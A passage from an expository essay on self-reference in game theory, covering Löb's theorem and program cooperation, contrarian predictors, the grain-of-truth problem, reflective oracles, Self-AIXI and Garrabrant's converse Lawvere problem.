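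This result rules out a method that works for every system, but it still allows a proof that a particular system is safe. Designers could avoid the regress by using a supervisor that does not modify itself, or that modifies itself only in ways they can verify. The Löbian obstacle differs because it prevents even a particular system from proving its own soundness.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code. In a game where each program either cooperates or defects, DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, up to a length limit set by k. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

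DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough, though it might seem that both programs could fail to find a proof and defect. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, they find it and cooperate. The system can prove this from the programs' code, and it has the form □P → P, with P as "both cooperate". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, due to Andrew Critch, then implies that the proof exists for such k.

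The agent trying to approve a successor needed to prove □P → P for statements P that it could not prove, which Löb's theorem rules out. For DupocBot, □P → P follows from how the program works, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P.

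## Comparing the result with limits on agents that predict themselves

A limit on prediction is closer to Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem than the Löbian obstacle, which concerns proof. The prediction limit involves an opponent who works out what a predictor expects and then does something else.

### An opponent who does the opposite

Suppose Ann and Bob play Matching Pennies repeatedly. Ann wins a round if the coins match, so she tries to predict Bob's next move and copy it. She uses a computer program that takes the moves so far and always returns a prediction. Bob has a copy of this program. Each round, he runs it to see which side Ann will expect, then shows the other side. Ann's prediction is always wrong, so she loses every round.

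Bob's play can be very simple. If Ann expects heads at first and then always expects Bob to repeat his last move, he alternates, starting with tails. A program that looks for alternation would predict this perfectly, but a Bob who runs that program and does the opposite of what it predicts would play differently. Every program that always returns a prediction has a *contrarian* of this kind, which is also a program, so no program can predict every program.

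Ann's program could give each side a probability instead of predicting one side. The contrarian then shows the side she considers less likely, or tails if she considers them equally likely, so she never gives his actual move a probability above ½. If she always answers ½, he shows tails every time and she never learns that he does.

Prediction is harder when both players try to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two players who have unlimited computing power and know each other's programs. If Ann were going to show heads, Bob would predict this and show tails, but then Ann would predict that and show tails too. No pair of moves is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each tries to predict by running the other's program, Ann's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Ann's, and neither ever moves. We could give both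 players a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, but they could not use it to find out what a program that uses the device will do.

### Predicting your own choice

An agent can also do the opposite of what it predicts it will do. If Ann's program predicts which side she will show and then shows the other, its prediction can't be right.

*Embedded Agency* discusses a sensible rule that comes close to this design. An agent that never tries an action may never learn its consequences. One remedy is for the agent to take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to follow the rule.

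An agent can also run into problems when it predicts itself correctly. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take $10. To compare the two, it might calculate its expected payoff given that it takes $5. But it gives taking $5 probability 0, so the calculation divides by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant treat these limits as problems for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent's model of the world has to include the agent, and a fully detailed model of the agent would have to be as big as the agent itself. There is another difficulty besides size. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can contain a complete description of its own code, but it still can't find out what it will do by running that code first, because the run would include the same attempt at prediction.

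In Demski and Garrabrant's other example, someone draws a map of a road that is still under construction, and the builders look at the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. This problem does not depend on size, so a more detailed map would not help.

Now suppose a predictor tells Ann which side of the coin she will show. There are four ways she can respond:

| Ann's response | Announcements that come true |
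|---|---|
| She does what the predictor announces | heads and tails |
| She always shows heads | heads |
| She always shows tails | tails |
| She does the opposite | none |

Ann's possible responses to an announced prediction correspond to the four operations on truth values in Lawvere's lemma, and doing the opposite of what was predicted corresponds to "not". If Ann does the opposite, a predictor can be accurate only if it doesn't tell her its prediction. If she does whatever it announces, either prediction would come true, so the predictor controls her by choosing which one to announce.

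### The grain-of-truth problem

Ann may not need to predict every possible program. A Bayesian player starts with a set of candidate strategies for the opponent, gives each a probability, updates these probabilities during the game, and plays a best response. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, if each player gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. They called this condition a "grain of truth".

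The difficulty is that Bob chooses his strategy in the same way. His strategy is a best response to his beliefs about Ann, so Ann's candidates must include such best responses, and Bob's candidates must include Ann's best responses. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a class of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and still includes the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in the class the others use.

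Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any belief about which of them the opponent uses. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the opponent does. But if we add Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains all the best responses.

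*An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2005) describes a similar failure, taken from work by John Nachbar. Each player believes that the other chooses with the same unknown probabilities in every round, whatever has happened before. The best response to this belief depends on what the opponent has done so far, so each player uses a strategy that the other considers impossible. If we add these strategies to the ones the players consider possible, the best responses become more complicated too. The repairs to belief models failed in a similar way, because adding the missing state changed which states D was true of.

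No probability distribution gives positive probability to every strategy, because there are uncountably many. The computable strategies are countable, but if Ann's predictions are computable, so is her contrarian. She must give him probability zero, because otherwise she would eventually learn to predict him, and she never does. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two players can't both meet this requirement, since each is part of the other's environment.

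### Answering at random

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein and colleagues had introduced the year before. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. This one answers questions of the form "Does this program output heads with a probability greater than p?" The program may flip coins and query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p, no if it is less, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

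A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting heads is greater than ½, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs heads with probability 1 − q.

- If q is less than ½, the program's probability of heads is greater than ½. The oracle must then always answer yes, so q is 1, which is a contradiction.
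- If q is greater than ½, the program's probability of heads is less than ½. The oracle must then always answer no, so q is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly ½, the program outputs heads with probability ½. The oracle may then answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

The same thing happens when Ann plays against a contrarian. Suppose she asks the oracle whether Bob is more likely to show heads than tails and copies the answer, while Bob asks the same about her and does the opposite. The only consistent outcome is that each shows heads with probability ½, so Ann now wins half the rounds on average. These probabilities are also the Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium.

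Random moves would not be enough if programs could read probabilities exactly. A program could then output tails if its own probability of heads is at least ½, and heads otherwise. No probability is consistent with this rule. With a reflective oracle, nobody can write such a program, because the oracle does not reveal when a probability is exactly ½.

### Strategies that use the oracle

The class that Leike and colleagues propose contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. It includes all computable strategies and also best responses to beliefs about the class itself. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, although we may never know when a guess is close enough.

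A grain of truth does not always lead to good play if the players do not know which game they are in. In an example from the same paper, one player of Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could do better, but each starts out nearly certain that any change would bring a payoff of 0 forever, so neither changes. Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, then picks again. Players who do this come to play approximate best responses in any computable game.

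In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players. They construct suitable beliefs for these players and prove that play in a known repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium, even if the players do not know that their opponents are also Bayesian.

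Several earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. Nachbar had proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet all of the following conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Each player has an approximate best response in the class.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.

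Wyeth and colleagues use a contrarian strategy to show that the oracle class does not meet the last condition. In round t, the contrarian asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and plays the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so the contrarian is certain to contradict each one in some round, even though it belongs to the class itself.

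Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. If the payoffs change by small random amounts, rational players will almost never be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they will not randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make them exactly indifferent. This answers the theorem, but the answer relies heavily on the oracle.

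The requirement that all the players use the same oracle is harder to justify. Several sets of answers may be consistent, and sharing an oracle ensures that everyone relies on the same one. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for people in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### A model of the world with the agent in it

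The same construction works for an agent that is unsure of its own future behavior. Wyeth and colleagues apply it to Self-AIXI, an idealized agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value, given its predictions of what it will do afterwards. Its choice does not depend on a prediction of that same choice, so it has no such prediction to contradict. Reflective oracles provide a class of strategies for which the agent's actual strategy is among those it considers possible for itself. The original account of Self-AIXI assumed this without giving such a class.

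*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself and any other agents. Such an agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, so it can treat what it does as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas both would defect in a Nash equilibrium.

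Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. They describe the result as "infinite-order theory of mind", because the agents' predictions of each other remain consistent however many layers we consider. This resembles the hierarchies of beliefs in a universal type structure, but it is not completeness in Brandenburger and Keisler's sense, which would require a possible agent for every statement about the others.

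### What corresponds to the diagonal formula

Lawvere's lemma allows an exact comparison of the two results. Each program that can use the oracle is assigned a number, and g(x, z) is the probability that program x outputs heads when given the number z. (If a program might never stop, the oracle assigns the missing probability.) One such program takes a number z and does the opposite of what program z would do when given z. Running program z might take forever, so it asks the oracle instead. By asking about different thresholds, it can narrow down g(z, z) as closely as it needs to output tails with exactly that probability and heads otherwise. The program stops with probability 1, even if z is its own number, and outputs heads with probability 1 − g(z, z). If its own number is x, then g(x, x) = 1 − g(x, x), so g(x, x) = ½. If g could only be 0 or 1, the same steps would lead to a contradiction.

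A class of strategies that contains the contrarian therefore plays the same role as a language that contains D:

| | Beliefs about each other | Predictions of each other |
|---|---|---|
| What the players consider | statements in a language | strategies in a class |
| Diagonal case | D | the contrarian |
| What cannot exist | a state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D | a deterministic program that predicts its own contrarian |
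| Escape by leaving something out | the positive language, which has no "not" | a small class, like the one for the prisoner's dilemma |
| Escape by adding a value | paraconsistent logic, where a statement and its negation can both be true | random answers, where heads can have probability ½ |

Each entry in the last row adds a value that "not" leaves unchanged. If a statement and its negation are both true, the same holds for the negated statement, and swapping heads and tails on a fair coin gives another fair coin.

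### Where the likeness fails

The most obvious difference is that Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem does not involve computation. It holds for any possibility relations, even ones no program could compute, so giving the players an oracle would not remove the hole.

But contrarians do not depend on computability assumptions either. Zambrano proves a similar result without them, for a model of a single game. In this model, each player has a decision rule that specifies what they would do for each type they might have had. Suppose that neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does, that the players consider a sufficiently varied set of rules possible for each other, and that at least some choices under these rules are predictable in principle. Then none of the rules is rational.

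In the proof, Zambrano constructs an "evil twin" for each rule. If Ann's rule has an evil twin among Bob's rules, then whenever she is confident of what he will do under that twin, her own rule leads her to a bad choice. So rational players must be using rules that the other considers impossible. They can still be right about each other's actions, and can even be in a Nash equilibrium, but they are wrong about how the other player chose those actions. Zambrano allows only deterministic rules, so the result leaves open whether random rules would avoid the problem.

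A more important difference is in what is required of the players' beliefs. One set of beliefs that gives every strategy in the class some probability is enough for a grain of truth. The closest equivalent in a belief model is a state in which a player rules nothing out, which helps with only the first of the six tests.

A grain of truth also excludes the kind of mistake that D describes, because Bob has not ruled out Ann's actual strategy if he gives it positive probability. Belief models have to allow this kind of mistake.

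In a belief model, a player either considers a state possible or does not, so nothing corresponds to the oracle's answer of ½. Letting the players hold probabilities does not change this, because D depends only on the supports of their beliefs. To avoid the contradiction as the oracle does, we would have to let Bob consider a state of Ann possible to some degree between 0 and 1, so that D could be half true of her. A complete model of this kind would need a state for every suitable way of assigning degrees to states.

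### The converse Lawvere problem

Scott Garrabrant asked for a space of this kind in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), but his reason was different: he wanted to model agents that observe one another. Each agent sees one other agent and then takes an action with some probability, so its policy assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every agent it might see. A small change in the observed agent should cause only a small change in this number, and a small change in an agent should cause only a small change in its policy. Garrabrant asked whether a space of agents can meet these conditions and include an agent for every continuous policy. Formally, this would be a space X with a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

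Garrabrant's colleagues call this the *converse Lawvere problem*. Lawvere's lemma says that if such a space exists, every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself leaves some number unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem already proves this, so the usual diagonal argument gives no contradiction. It does give one if we replace the interval with a circle, because a half turn moves every point.

The belief model with digits, which is complete for compact sets, solves almost the same problem with truth values instead of numbers. Continuity in that model is one-sided, because a small change in a state can rule out something that was possible but can't make possible something that was ruled out. Negation would swap these two directions, so it is not continuous in this sense and the diagonal argument can't use it.

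With the interval, "not" becomes the continuous function that takes p to 1 − p, which leaves ½ unchanged. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't rule out the spaces in either case, but they might still not exist. For the interval, no solution exists if the policies have the *exponential topology*, in which agents' policies vary continuously exactly when their output varies continuously with both the agent and what it observes. A partial solution in the discussion of Garrabrant's problem uses two notions of closeness for the same agents, a stricter one for the agents that act and a looser one for the agents they observe.

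Garrabrant had first asked for a one-to-one match between agents and policies that is continuous in both directions, and Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible. Such a match would give us a continuous way to choose, for every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, a number that the function leaves unchanged. We can't do this because the function that adds a tiny amount to each number but never goes above 1 leaves only 1 unchanged, while the function that subtracts a tiny amount but never goes below 0 leaves only 0 unchanged. As the amounts shrink to zero, both functions approach the one that changes nothing, so a continuous choice would have to pick both 1 and 0 for it.

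According to another comment on the problem, agents with continuous policies can't play Matching Pennies perfectly. Ann's best response jumps from tails to heads when Bob's probability of heads passes ½, and a continuous policy can only approximate this jump. A player with a reflective oracle can make the jump, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly ½.
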